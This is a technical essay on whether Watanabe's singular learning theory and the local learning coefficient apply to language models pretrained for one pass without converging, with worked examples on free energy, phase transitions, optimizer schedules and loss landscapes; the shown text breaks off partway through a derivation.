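# Equilibrium Bayesian theory and neural networks trained for one epoch without converging

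## Background: the Bayesian theory of singular models and how language models are trained

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same predictions. The statistician Sumio Watanabe founded it around 2000 with tools from algebraic geometry. Some AI safety researchers now use its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, to track how structure forms in a network during training.

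The theorems behind that quantity concern a Bayesian learner with a large sample, and they hold around minima of the loss. Language model training instead uses an optimizer that adjusts a single set of parameters step by step, processes most of the text only once, and stops on a schedule. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

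### Loss, posterior and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter w, which is a list of numbers. In a neural network, w consists of all the adjustable weights. We write p(x|w) for the probability that the model with parameter w gives to an observation x. The usual measure of misfit is the negative log likelihood, −log p(x|w). It is zero when p(x|w) is 1, about 0.69 when p(x|w) is 1/2, and grows without bound as p(x|w) approaches zero.

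Averaging this misfit over n samples gives the empirical loss, L_n(w). Averaging it over the true distribution that generates the data gives the population loss, L(w), which we cannot compute exactly because we only have samples. The excess loss of a parameter is its loss minus the lowest loss the family can reach.

A Bayesian learner does not pick one w. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters, and reweights each parameter by the probability that parameter gave to the data. For n independent samples those probabilities multiply, and their product is exp(−n L_n(w)). The result is the posterior:

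posterior(w) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw.

The normalizing integral Z_n is the probability of the whole sample averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm, F_n = −log Z_n, is the free energy. A low free energy means that the model and its prior together predicted the data well.

The term "equilibrium" comes from an exact correspondence with physics. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, matches the total loss n L_n(w) to a system's energy and the posterior to its equilibrium state, the distribution over configurations that no longer changes with time. The Bayesian theory gives the posterior for each sample size but does not describe how it is reached.

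The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the same integral taken over only that region. The region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−free energy), so a region whose free energy is lower than another's by 5 has about 150 times the posterior probability.

### What makes a model singular

Classical statistics works with regular models, in which different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix is the average, over data, of the gradient of log p(x|w) with respect to w multiplied by its own transpose, and it measures how fast the predictions change as w changes. If the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, moving w slightly along the corresponding eigenvector leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

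Even a network with two weights can be singular. An example is f(x) = abx, which multiplies the input by one weight and then the other. The settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) both give the function 6x, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6. Moving along this curve doesn't change the function, so the Fisher information matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every point on it. If the true function is zero, the best parameters form the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. At the origin, where the lines cross, every entry of the matrix is zero, so the loss has no bowl-shaped approximation there.

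Larger networks have many more ways to change their weights without changing the function they compute. Two neurons in the same layer can be swapped. If a neuron uses the common ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, its incoming weights can be doubled and its outgoing weights halved. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, finds the same property in mixture models, matrix factorizations and Markov models, and concludes that almost all models with hidden variables or layered structure are singular.

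### The local learning coefficient

The number of parameters d is a reasonable measure of a regular model's complexity, but it overstates the complexity of a singular model, because many directions in parameter space have no effect on what the model computes. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) replace d with a measure of how many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well.

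Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) and m is its multiplicity. In most simple cases m is 1 and the law reduces to V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that near-optimal parameters stay plentiful even at a strict tolerance.

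Three losses with two parameters each, and a minimum value of zero at the origin, show the range.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, where λ is always d/2.

The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ also has a single minimum, but it is flatter there. Substituting wᵢ = ε^(1/4) uᵢ turns the region where the loss is below ε into the region u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ < 1, which has an area of about 3.7. Changing back to the original coordinates multiplies that area by ε^(1/4) for each coordinate, so the volume is about 3.7 ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2.

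The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. In the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |w₁| < ε^(1/2)/w₂². If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), this bound exceeds 1, so every w₁ in the square satisfies it. Integrating over w₂ gives a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

| Loss | λ | Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 |
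|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 0.9% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 19% |

Two rules in Watanabe's reviews give the same exponents without an integral. For two losses in separate variables, the coefficient λ of their sum is the sum of their λs, and the λ of their product is the smaller of the two. The single-variable losses w² and w⁴ have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4, respectively.

A tie under the second rule raises the multiplicity m above 1. For example, when the true function is zero, the two-weight network has loss a²b², up to a constant. Levine calculates that the volume of parameters with loss below ε scales as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

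Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter when the tolerated error halves. Each halving requires one extra bit when λ = 1 and a quarter of a bit when λ = 1/4. λ depends on the data distribution through the population loss, so the same network can have different coefficients on different tasks. Exact values are known for only a few families of models; for others, researchers rely on a sampling-based estimate.

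### Watanabe's free energy formula

The volume law matters because it controls the free energy. For a region around a minimum w*, as n grows,

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The first term comes from factoring exp(−n L_n(w*)) out of the integral and taking that factor's negative logarithm. This leaves a weight of roughly exp(−n × excess loss over w*) inside the integral, which is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and negligible where it is well above. The remaining integral is therefore approximately the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, this volume is a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives the other terms.

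The full proof must also control the random fluctuations of L_n, which is hard near a singularity. Watanabe did this using a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which allows the excess loss to be written as a product of powers of new coordinates.

The first term, n L_n(w*), is the misfit of the best parameter in the region, and it grows in proportion to the sample size. The second is the complexity penalty, which grows far more slowly, since ten times as much data adds only 2.3λ. The third is absent when m = 1 and small otherwise, since log log n is about 3.3 even for a trillion samples. The O(1) remainder is random but stays bounded in probability as n grows, and it includes the effect of the prior density near w*. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula gives the older (d/2) log n penalty of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. The theory also uses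 λ to predict the learning curve, with an average excess loss of λ/n when the model family contains the truth.

The formula requires that the samples be independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the loss be an analytic function of the parameters (one that equals its own power series near each point), and that the prior be positive at w*. The point w* must be a local minimum of the population loss and at least as degenerate as any equally good point in its region. The formula also requires relatively finite variance, which means that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other is at most a fixed multiple of the ratio's mean. This condition holds automatically when some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

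### How the favoured region changes with sample size

Suppose a model has two minima. Minimum A has loss 0.30 and λ = 2. Minimum B fits better, with loss 0.28, but has λ = 6. If m = 1 for both and we ignore the bounded terms, the free energies are 0.30n + 2 log n near A and 0.28n + 6 log n near B.

| n | Free energy near A | Free energy near B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.2 | 55.6 | over 10 million to 1 for A |
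| 1,000 | 313.8 | 321.4 | about 2,000 to 1 for A |
| 1,457 | 451.7 | 451.7 | even |
| 2,000 | 615.2 | 605.6 | about 15,000 to 1 for B |

With little data, almost all the posterior probability lies near A, although B has the lower loss at every n. B fits better by 0.02 per sample, but its complexity penalty is larger by 4 log n. These balance when 0.02n = 4 log n, at a critical sample size of about 1,457. The posterior shifts abruptly around this point, from ten-to-one odds for A at roughly 1,325 samples to ten-to-one odds for B at roughly 1,590. A model with many minima can pass through a series of such jumps, from simple regions with high loss to complex regions with low loss. This series is called the singular learning process, and each jump is a Bayesian phase transition.

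When two minima have equal loss, the linear terms cancel and the odds for the one with the smaller λ grow as a power of n, so no reversal occurs. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to program synthesis, cautions that terms of order n, log n, log log n and constant size can all compete in finite samples.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked a prediction of this kind against a real posterior. Their model is a small network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weights form six vectors in a plane, and good solutions place the vector tips at the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves one input out, has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because it constrains three more parameters,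 each of which adds one half.

Chen and colleagues also included a constant of about 2.75 for the prior, which gives less weight to the hexagon's larger parameters. This puts the predicted switch at n = 601. When they drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700. Without the constant, the same equation gives about 445, so a prediction from the loss and λ alone would have been far too low at sample sizes in the hundreds.

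### Pretraining a language model

A language model is also a family p(x|w), where x is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative log probability of the actual next token, averaged over positions. Empirical loss and population loss have the same meanings as above.

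Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict large amounts of general text. It handles one parameter vector at a time, with no distribution over parameters, and starts from random values. At each optimizer step the software takes a minibatch, a small batch of sequences from the training data, and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch. It then moves the weights a short distance in a direction that lowers the loss. In the plainest version the update is

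w ← w − η × (minibatch gradient),

where η is the learning rate. The minibatch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the population loss, because each batch holds only a sliver of the data.

Practical optimizers modify this step. AdamW rescales it separately for each weight, and Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit. Most recipes also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compares the recipes of recent open frontier models and finds that they have converged on Muon, with a weight decay of around 0.1 and several hundred training tokens per active parameter. These are mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a fraction of their weights, called the active parameters.

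The learning rate follows a schedule fixed in advance. It rises from near zero during a warmup and later falls, either along a cosine curve or after staying constant for a long time. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, and pretraining usually makes about one pass over most of its data. The software periodically saves the current weights as a checkpoint.

The number of optimizer steps is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens per batch. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, on 7.1 trillion tokens. Each minibatch held 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens, so pretraining took roughly 423,000 steps.

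NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run. The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. The learning rate rose to 0.00025 over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed there until the last 5 trillion, and then fell to a hundredth of that value. After about 15 trillion tokens, NVIDIA switched from a data mixture chosen for diversity to one chosen for quality. It saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and tried many weighted averages of these checkpoints. The next stage of training started from one of those averages, taken over a window of 500 billion tokens, so it started from weights that the optimizer itself had never reached.

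## The objection stated: four assumptions that pretraining breaks

Language model pretraining departs from the setting of Watanabe's theorems in several ways at once. The objection to applying those theorems starts from four things they assume:

1. The parameter of interest is a local minimum of the population loss.
2. The learner's parameters follow an equilibrium distribution, the posterior.
3. The sample size n is large enough for the leading terms of the free energy formula, n L_n(w*) and λ log n, to outweigh the rest.
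4. The data are a fixed set of n independent samples from one distribution.

Pretraining stops while the loss is still falling, so it reaches neither a minimum nor equilibrium. Its sample may or may not be large enough. It also uses a stream of fresh batches instead of a fixed data set, and the data mixture can change partway through, as it did in NVIDIA's run. According to the objection, the theorems therefore do not apply to a pretrained language model. Their predictions could still hold for such a model, but would need separate evidence.

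Researchers who use the theory grant much of this. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that the LLC exists only at local minima, although they compute its estimate throughout training. Their co-author Daniel Murfet writes that critical points of the loss dominate the phases of Bayesian learning, and adds the condition "at least for sufficiently large n" when comparing phase transitions. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that the local steady state of plain stochastic gradient descent, "if it exists", is effectively a tempered posterior.

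### Each assumption can fail alone

A model with one parameter shows that these are separate failures. Let w be the estimated mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 and true mean 0. The excess loss is w²/2, λ is 1/2, and the posterior after n samples has a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

Suppose the model allows only values of w from 1 upwards, and a Bayesian learner computes the exact posterior from a million fixed samples. The best allowed value is w = 1, but the loss would keep falling below it, so the posterior concentrates near w = 1. This example breaks only the assumption that the posterior concentrates at a minimum where the slope is zero. Near w = 1, the loss rises in proportion to the distance from that point, so the volume of parameters within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε. The log n term therefore has a coefficient of 1, twice what the formula gives at the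 true minimum.

A sampler can be at the minimum without having reached equilibrium. If a noisy sampler starts at the minimum, w = 0, and stops after one tiny step, it is still almost exactly at the minimum, but its distribution has not had time to spread to the width of the posterior. This can happen however much data there is.

In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, the sample was too small but the other three assumptions held, and the loss and λ alone predicted the switch from pentagon to hexagon too early. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives another possible example, a network that learns modular addition. Experiments on it confirm the predictions that mean field theory, an approximation from physics, makes for Bayesian learning, but the post counts the case as a failure of singular learning theory.

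Finally, suppose the learner draws a fresh sample x at every step and updates w ← w − 0.01(w − x). The parameter settles into an equilibrium distribution around the population minimum, with a standard deviation that stays near 0.07 however long training runs. The posterior's standard deviation would shrink to 0.001 after a million samples. The learning rate sets the spread of the equilibrium distribution, so the number of samples seen is not the n in Watanabe's formula.

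### Whether pretrained models sit near critical points

The gradient of the population loss is zero at a critical point, so the size of the gradient late in training seems a natural test of whether a model has reached one. *OPEN-1B* (2026) gives unusually full records for a 1.6-billion-parameter language model trained on 400 billion tokens. After warmup, the median norm of the model's minibatch gradient was 0.128.

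That number is not very informative by itself, because a minibatch gradient is mostly noise. Even a model that has learned a coin's exact bias has a nonzero gradient on most small batches of tosses, since the share of heads in the batch rarely equals the bias. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) argues that gradient norms in single-epoch training would not reach zero even near a minimum, because the next token is uncertain even for a good model.

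In Defazio's own experiment, a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. The cause was not a retreat from a minimum. Many layers feed into a normalization step, which cancels any change in the overall scale of their weights. For such a layer the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The two effects balance when

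gradient norm / weight norm = √(2 × weight decay / learning rate).

A schedule that cuts the learning rate tenfold therefore raises the target ratio by a factor of about 3.2. When Defazio reduced weight decay in step with the learning rate, most of the increase disappeared and the loss improved. In other experiments, the gradient norm also varied with weight decay. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) found that the norm more than doubled over a run with weight decay of 0.05 but stayed steadier at 0.002, and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found a large late rise at 0.5. So the gradient norms in a training log are a poor measure of distance from a critical point.

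A better test averages the gradient over the whole training set, which removes the minibatch noise. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports this test for ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet data set and for a small Transformer-XL language model. In the image runs, the loss settled whenever the learning rate stayed constant for long enough, but the full gradient did not approach zero. Extending one image run to 300 epochs did not help, and a smaller learning rate gave a larger gradient. The language model showed the same pattern. The gradient could reach zero on CIFAR-10, an easier image data set.

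Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. With a learning rate of 0.01, it converges to a critical point. At 0.04, it ends up moving among a few points, so the average loss is steady although the gradient at each point is not zero. They prove that the distribution of a network's weights can also approach one that further steps barely change. So a network trained on a fixed data set can approach equilibrium without approaching a minimum, though this equilibrium need not be the Bayesian posterior. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) adds that some statistics of the function a network computes can settle even when its weights have no single long-run distribution.

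Weight decay can remove critical points. If rescaling some weights leaves the predictions unchanged, shrinking them always lowers the penalty, so the penalized loss has no critical point where those weights are nonzero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves a result of this kind. The result applies to the penalized loss that the optimizer minimizes, but the population loss alone may still have minima.

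There is also evidence that training passes near critical points. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that must predict each token from the few tokens before it. Parameters that use too few of those tokens are suboptimal, but the gradient there is close to zero when the context is long enough to estimate frequencies accurately. Such a plateau is near a critical point but is not a minimum.

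The loss curve is more direct evidence about the end of training. For *OPEN-1B*, the loss on a fixed set of held-out text was 2.70 after 100 billion tokens, 2.63 after 200 billion, 2.60 after 300 billion and 2.58 at the end. A power law in the number of tokens fits the curve well, with no sign of a floor. Some parts of the network had nearly stopped changing in size, such as the input embeddings after about 250 billion tokens, but the value projection weights were still growing.

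The run stopped well short of a minimum by the posterior's standard. Between 300 and 350 billion tokens, the loss fell by only about a millionth per optimizer step, which suggests a nearby critical point, but the posterior multiplies every loss difference by the number of samples, n. If each token counts as one sample, a difference of 0.01 over 400 billion tokens adds 4 billion to the free energy, and λ would have to be about 150 million lower to offset it.

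### The drop when the learning rate falls

Part of that unfinished descent depends on the learning rate. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant until near the end of training. During the constant phase, the loss stays higher than under a cosine schedule, but it drops sharply when the rate does, often to a better final value. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by describing the loss landscape as a "river valley", with steep hillsides and a gently descending river between them.

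Their simplest example is the loss s x²/2 − y, where s is large. Minibatch noise makes x bounce between the sides of a valley, while y grows steadily and lowers the loss. A steeper valley (larger s) keeps x closer to the centre but raises the loss more for the same distance, and the two effects roughly cancel. The extra loss from bouncing is therefore proportional to the learning rate and to the variance of the noise. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of it. A high learning rate also moves y further in each step, so the final loss is lower if the rate stays high for a long time and drops just before training stops.

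This loss has no critical point, because its slope along y is always −1. The general theorems of Wen and colleagues likewise assume that the gradient norm stays above a positive constant throughout the region around the river. They therefore assume the absence of a minimum and did not measure it in a language model.

They did measure the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle of the line joining the two checkpoints. When they instead lowered the learning rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line.

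Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, reproduced both shapes in a language model with 160 million parameters and in a small image classifier. The image classifier result weakens one proposed cause of the valley. Wen and colleagues suggested that predictable tokens form the river and uncertain ones the hillsides, and they showed in a toy language that the loss is steeper where the next word is less certain. If image classifiers have the same valleys, the valleys can't be specific to language.

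The interpolation test also cannot distinguish a river valley from an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. Two noisy sets of parameters on opposite sides of a bowl would also have a dip in loss between them, and lowering the learning rate would reduce the loss from either one. Belloni and colleagues discuss one such rival explanation, in which the loss curve follows a bound from convex optimization and needs no special landscape. They checked a weak form of convexity, which requires the descent direction to point partly towards the final parameters, and it held at nearly all the checkpoints they tried. The sharp drop therefore shows that the weights were well above the valley floor during the constant phase. The steady fall of loss with more tokens is better evidence that the floor itself still slopes.

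The picture has become common in work on optimizers. *Through the River* (2025) notes that several groups reached similar geometries under names such as "ravine" and "ill-conditioned valley", and *AMUSE* (2026) lists new optimizers designed around it. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) predicts that momentum, which averages recent gradients, helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate, and reports language model pretraining experiments that support this prediction. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) separates the fast motion across the valley from the slow motion along it, so some directions can be in equilibrium while others drift steadily.

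The blog post *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) argues that gradient noise can substitute for a true minimum. Once differences in loss across a region are too small to distinguish from the noise, the whole region is effectively flat for the optimizer, whatever the exact population loss is there. The relevant geometry would then depend on the learning rate and batch size, whereas the LLC does not.

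### Whether pretraining still makes one pass

Pretraining breaks the assumption of a fixed data set only if it uses fresh data. The *OPEN-1B* run did, covering 0.89 of an epoch of each source and using no document twice, although its developers left in near-duplicates shared by two of the web collections. One open model with 1.6 billion parameters is not enough evidence to tell what the largest developers do.

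The pressure to repeat data is growing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Mixture-of-experts models add to the demand for data. According to *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), they can use more than 30 times the usual "Chinchilla" ratio of tokens to active parameters. That ratio is about 20, so these models can use over 600 tokens per active parameter.

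In the standard earlier study of repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a scaling law in which each further epoch lowers the loss, but by less each time. Kim and colleagues dispute this. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and found that, with the usual settings, the loss eventually rose as they added epochs. They also point out that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most overfitted runs when fitting the law.

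Stronger regularization made repetition work much better. The best settings Kim and colleagues found were:

| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The usual weight decay is 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered the predicted limit to 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best combination of methods matches the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes further regularization methods and scaling laws for training with limited data.

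Training for many epochs restores the fixed data set of the Bayesian theory, but it makes it harder to assume that the network is near the minimum of the population loss, which the theorems concern. The optimizer now descends the empirical loss, and after enough passes, further training raises the population loss. The strong dependence on weight decay, with 200 million tokens and up to 1.4 billion parameters, also suggests that the sample is not large in the theory's sense. Weight decay acts roughly like a prior, and the prior's contribution to the free energy should stop mattering as n grows.

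### Two general replies

One reply is that the theory is an idealized model of training, not a literal description. Hoogland and colleagues call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy and use it to decide where to look for stages in a training run. A commenter on *My criticism of singular learning theory* also acknowledges that one of their arguments works by "presuming some relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD". This is a reasonable way to use a theory, but experiments then have to show whether the analogy holds. The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found mostly matched real changes in what their models could do. In some stages, however, the LLC estimate fell, whereas it rises in the standard example of a Bayesian phase transition.

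The other reply is that the LLC is a property of the geometry, whatever process produced the parameters. The volume law does not involve a learner, and Hoogland and colleagues also describe training as noisy motion over the population loss, whose shape would affect the path with or without a posterior. This answers the objections about equilibrium, sample size and the data stream, at least for the definition, but the definition still requires a minimum, which an unconverged network has not reached. For that reason Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, treats values measured during training as properties of the landscape at a chosen scale, and calls them learning coefficients only under stricter conditions. In practice researchers add a Gaussian pull towards the checkpoint, which lets them compute an estimate there but changes what it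 measures.

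## The free energy around a parameter that is not a critical point

The LLC is defined by a volume calculation with a tolerance ε. We can try the same calculation at a checkpoint w* where the gradient g of the population loss is not zero, but the answer no longer depends on the model.

### Volume exponents in a fixed neighbourhood

If the loss is L(w) = w²/2, the checkpoint is w = 1, and its neighbourhood is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, then every parameter between 0.5 and 1 has a lower loss than the checkpoint. The parameters in the neighbourhood with loss at most L(1) + ε therefore fill the interval from 0.5 to about 1 + ε, whose length approaches 0.5 as ε goes to zero.

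The same thing happens with d parameters. In a small enough ball around w*, the loss is almost linear, so about half the ball has a lower loss than the centre. As ε goes to zero, the volume approaches about half the ball's volume. Because this limit is a positive constant, the volume scales as ε⁰, so the exponent is 0 at every non-critical point of every model.

We could instead measure the excess loss from the lowest loss in the ball. For a linear loss, the lowest point lies on the boundary, straight downhill from the centre. In a ball of radius r, the points within ε of the lowest loss form a cap of height ε/|g|. At a distance s from the tip of the cap, the cross-section has radius about √(2rs), so its (d − 1)-dimensional volume is proportional to s^((d−1)/2). Integrating from s = 0 to s = ε/|g| gives a volume proportional to ε^((d+1)/2).

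At a minimum inside the parameter space, the LLC is never more than d/2, because a smooth loss rises at most quadratically there. By this measure, then, a plain slope would be more complex than any minimum. Other neighbourhoods give other exponents for the same linear loss:

| Neighbourhood | Where the loss is lowest | Exponent | Value for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | One point on the sphere | (d + 1)/2 | 500.5 |
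| Cube with a face at right angles to the gradient | A whole face | 1 | 1 |
| Cube, with no component of the gradient equal to zero | A corner | d | 1,000 |

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that the exponent at a minimizer always lies between 0 and d. It equals d at the corner of the cube. In each row, the exponent describes the shape of the neighbourhood and contains no information about the network.

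Choosing a better neighbourhood would not solve this problem. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Near any non-critical point, one such change makes the excess loss equal to the first coordinate, u₁. The excess loss therefore has the same local form at every non-critical point of every model with d parameters, so any local measure with the same invariance must give all these points the same value. A measure that distinguishes between unconverged checkpoints has to depend on the choice of coordinates or on a length scale.

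These coordinates also show where Watanabe's proof fails at a non-critical point. Near a minimum, Hironaka's theorem gives coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element contains a factor u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The coefficient λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4, as found earlier. The powers are even because the excess loss near a minimum is never negative. At a non-critical point the excess loss u₁ takes both signs, so it cannot be written as a product of even powers, and exp(−n u₁) is largest at the edge of the region of integration.

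An odd power is not a problem if the parameter space itself ends at that point, as in the earlier model that allowed only w ≥ 1. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) includes such edges when it extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. For a power ℓ, the ratio at the edge is (h₁ + 1)/ℓ. The model with w ≥ 1 has ℓ = 1 and h₁ = 0, so its coefficient is 1, as before. Unlike the edge of a ball around a checkpoint, which the researcher chooses, this edge is part of the model.

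### A quadratic loss with a Gaussian pull

In practice, Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian centred on w*. They also temper the posterior, which means that they multiply the total loss by an inverse temperature β; values below 1 broaden the distribution. If we use the population loss, n and β appear only through their product, the sampling scale t = nβ. The localized posterior is then proportional to

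exp(−t L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²).

The localization strength γ is the precision of the Gaussian, which is one divided by its variance in each direction. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the checkpoint.

To calculate the free energy, we approximate the loss by its second-order expansion. With x = w − w*,

L(w* + x) = L(w*) + gᵀx + ½ xᵀHx.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss. Let A = tH + γI. The exponent of the localized posterior is −t L(w*) − t gᵀx − ½ xᵀAx, and completing the square turns it into

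−t L(w*) + (t²/2) gᵀA⁻¹g − ½ (x + tA⁻¹g)ᵀ A (x + tA⁻¹g).

The last part describes a Gaussian centred at x = −tA⁻¹g, and its integral is (2π)^(d/2)/√(det A). We divide by (2π/γ)^(d/2), the integral of the localizing Gaussian alone, so that this Gaussian acts as a proper prior. The negative logarithm of the result is the free energy:

F = t L(w*) − (t²/2) gᵀ(tH + γI)⁻¹g + ½ log det(I + tH/γ).

The first term is the misfit at the checkpoint, multiplied by the sampling scale. The second is zero at a critical point. Elsewhere it lowers the free energy because the samples can move downhill, which shifts their centre by −tA⁻¹g from the checkpoint. The third is the complexity penalty, which measures how much the loss reduces the volume of the localizing Gaussian by penalizing the curved directions.

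Along an eigenvector of H with curvature κ and slope g, the second and third terms contribute

−t²g² / (2(tκ + γ)) + ½ log(1 + tκ/γ).

The table below gives these contributions for a slope of 0.1, with t = 1,000 and γ = 200, the settings Elliott and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Curvature κ | Shift downhill | Slope term | Volume term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −4.2 | +0.90 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −25 | 0 |
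| −0.1 | 1.0 | −50 | −0.35 |
| −0.2 or below | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

The slope term is far larger than the volume term in each of the first three rows, even though the slope is modest. The flat direction has no complexity penalty, and only the Gaussian limits how far the samples move. Cai solves the case of an exactly linear loss, in which the samples keep the width of the localizing Gaussian and their centre moves a distance t|g|/γ. In the negatively curved direction, the loss falls faster the further the samples move. They spread wider than the Gaussian, so the volume term is negative as well.

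The integral of the quadratic approximation is finite only if tH + γI is positive definite, which means that γ must exceed t times the magnitude of the most negative curvature. Otherwise the negative curvature is stronger than the pull, and the integral diverges. A language model's loss is never negative, so the true integral is finite and the true free energy cannot fall below zero. The divergence means that the samples leave the region where the second-order expansion is accurate.

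The slope term also depends on how we parameterize the function. In the earlier network f(x) = abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 6) and (2, 3) compute the same function. The loss depends only on the product ab, so its gradient is proportional to (b, a), and the gradient's squared length is proportional to 37 at (1, 6) and 13 at (2, 3). If γ is large enough to make curvature negligible, the slope term is about 2.8 times as large at (1, 6) as at (2, 3).

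The second-order expansion also doesn't capture minima that are flatter than quadratic. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at zero, so the formula gives it no penalty, although its λ is 1/4. With γ fixed, the exact integral gives the ¼ log t penalty, but only once t is much larger than γ². At t = 1,000 and γ = 200, the exact penalty is about 0.06, so this direction is almost indistinguishable from a flat one.

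### Which limits give back a logarithm

Suppose first that γ is fixed, t grows, and every curvature is positive. For large t the formula becomes

F ≈ t L(w_min) + (γ/2) |w_min − w*|² + (d/2) log t + ½ log det(H/γ),

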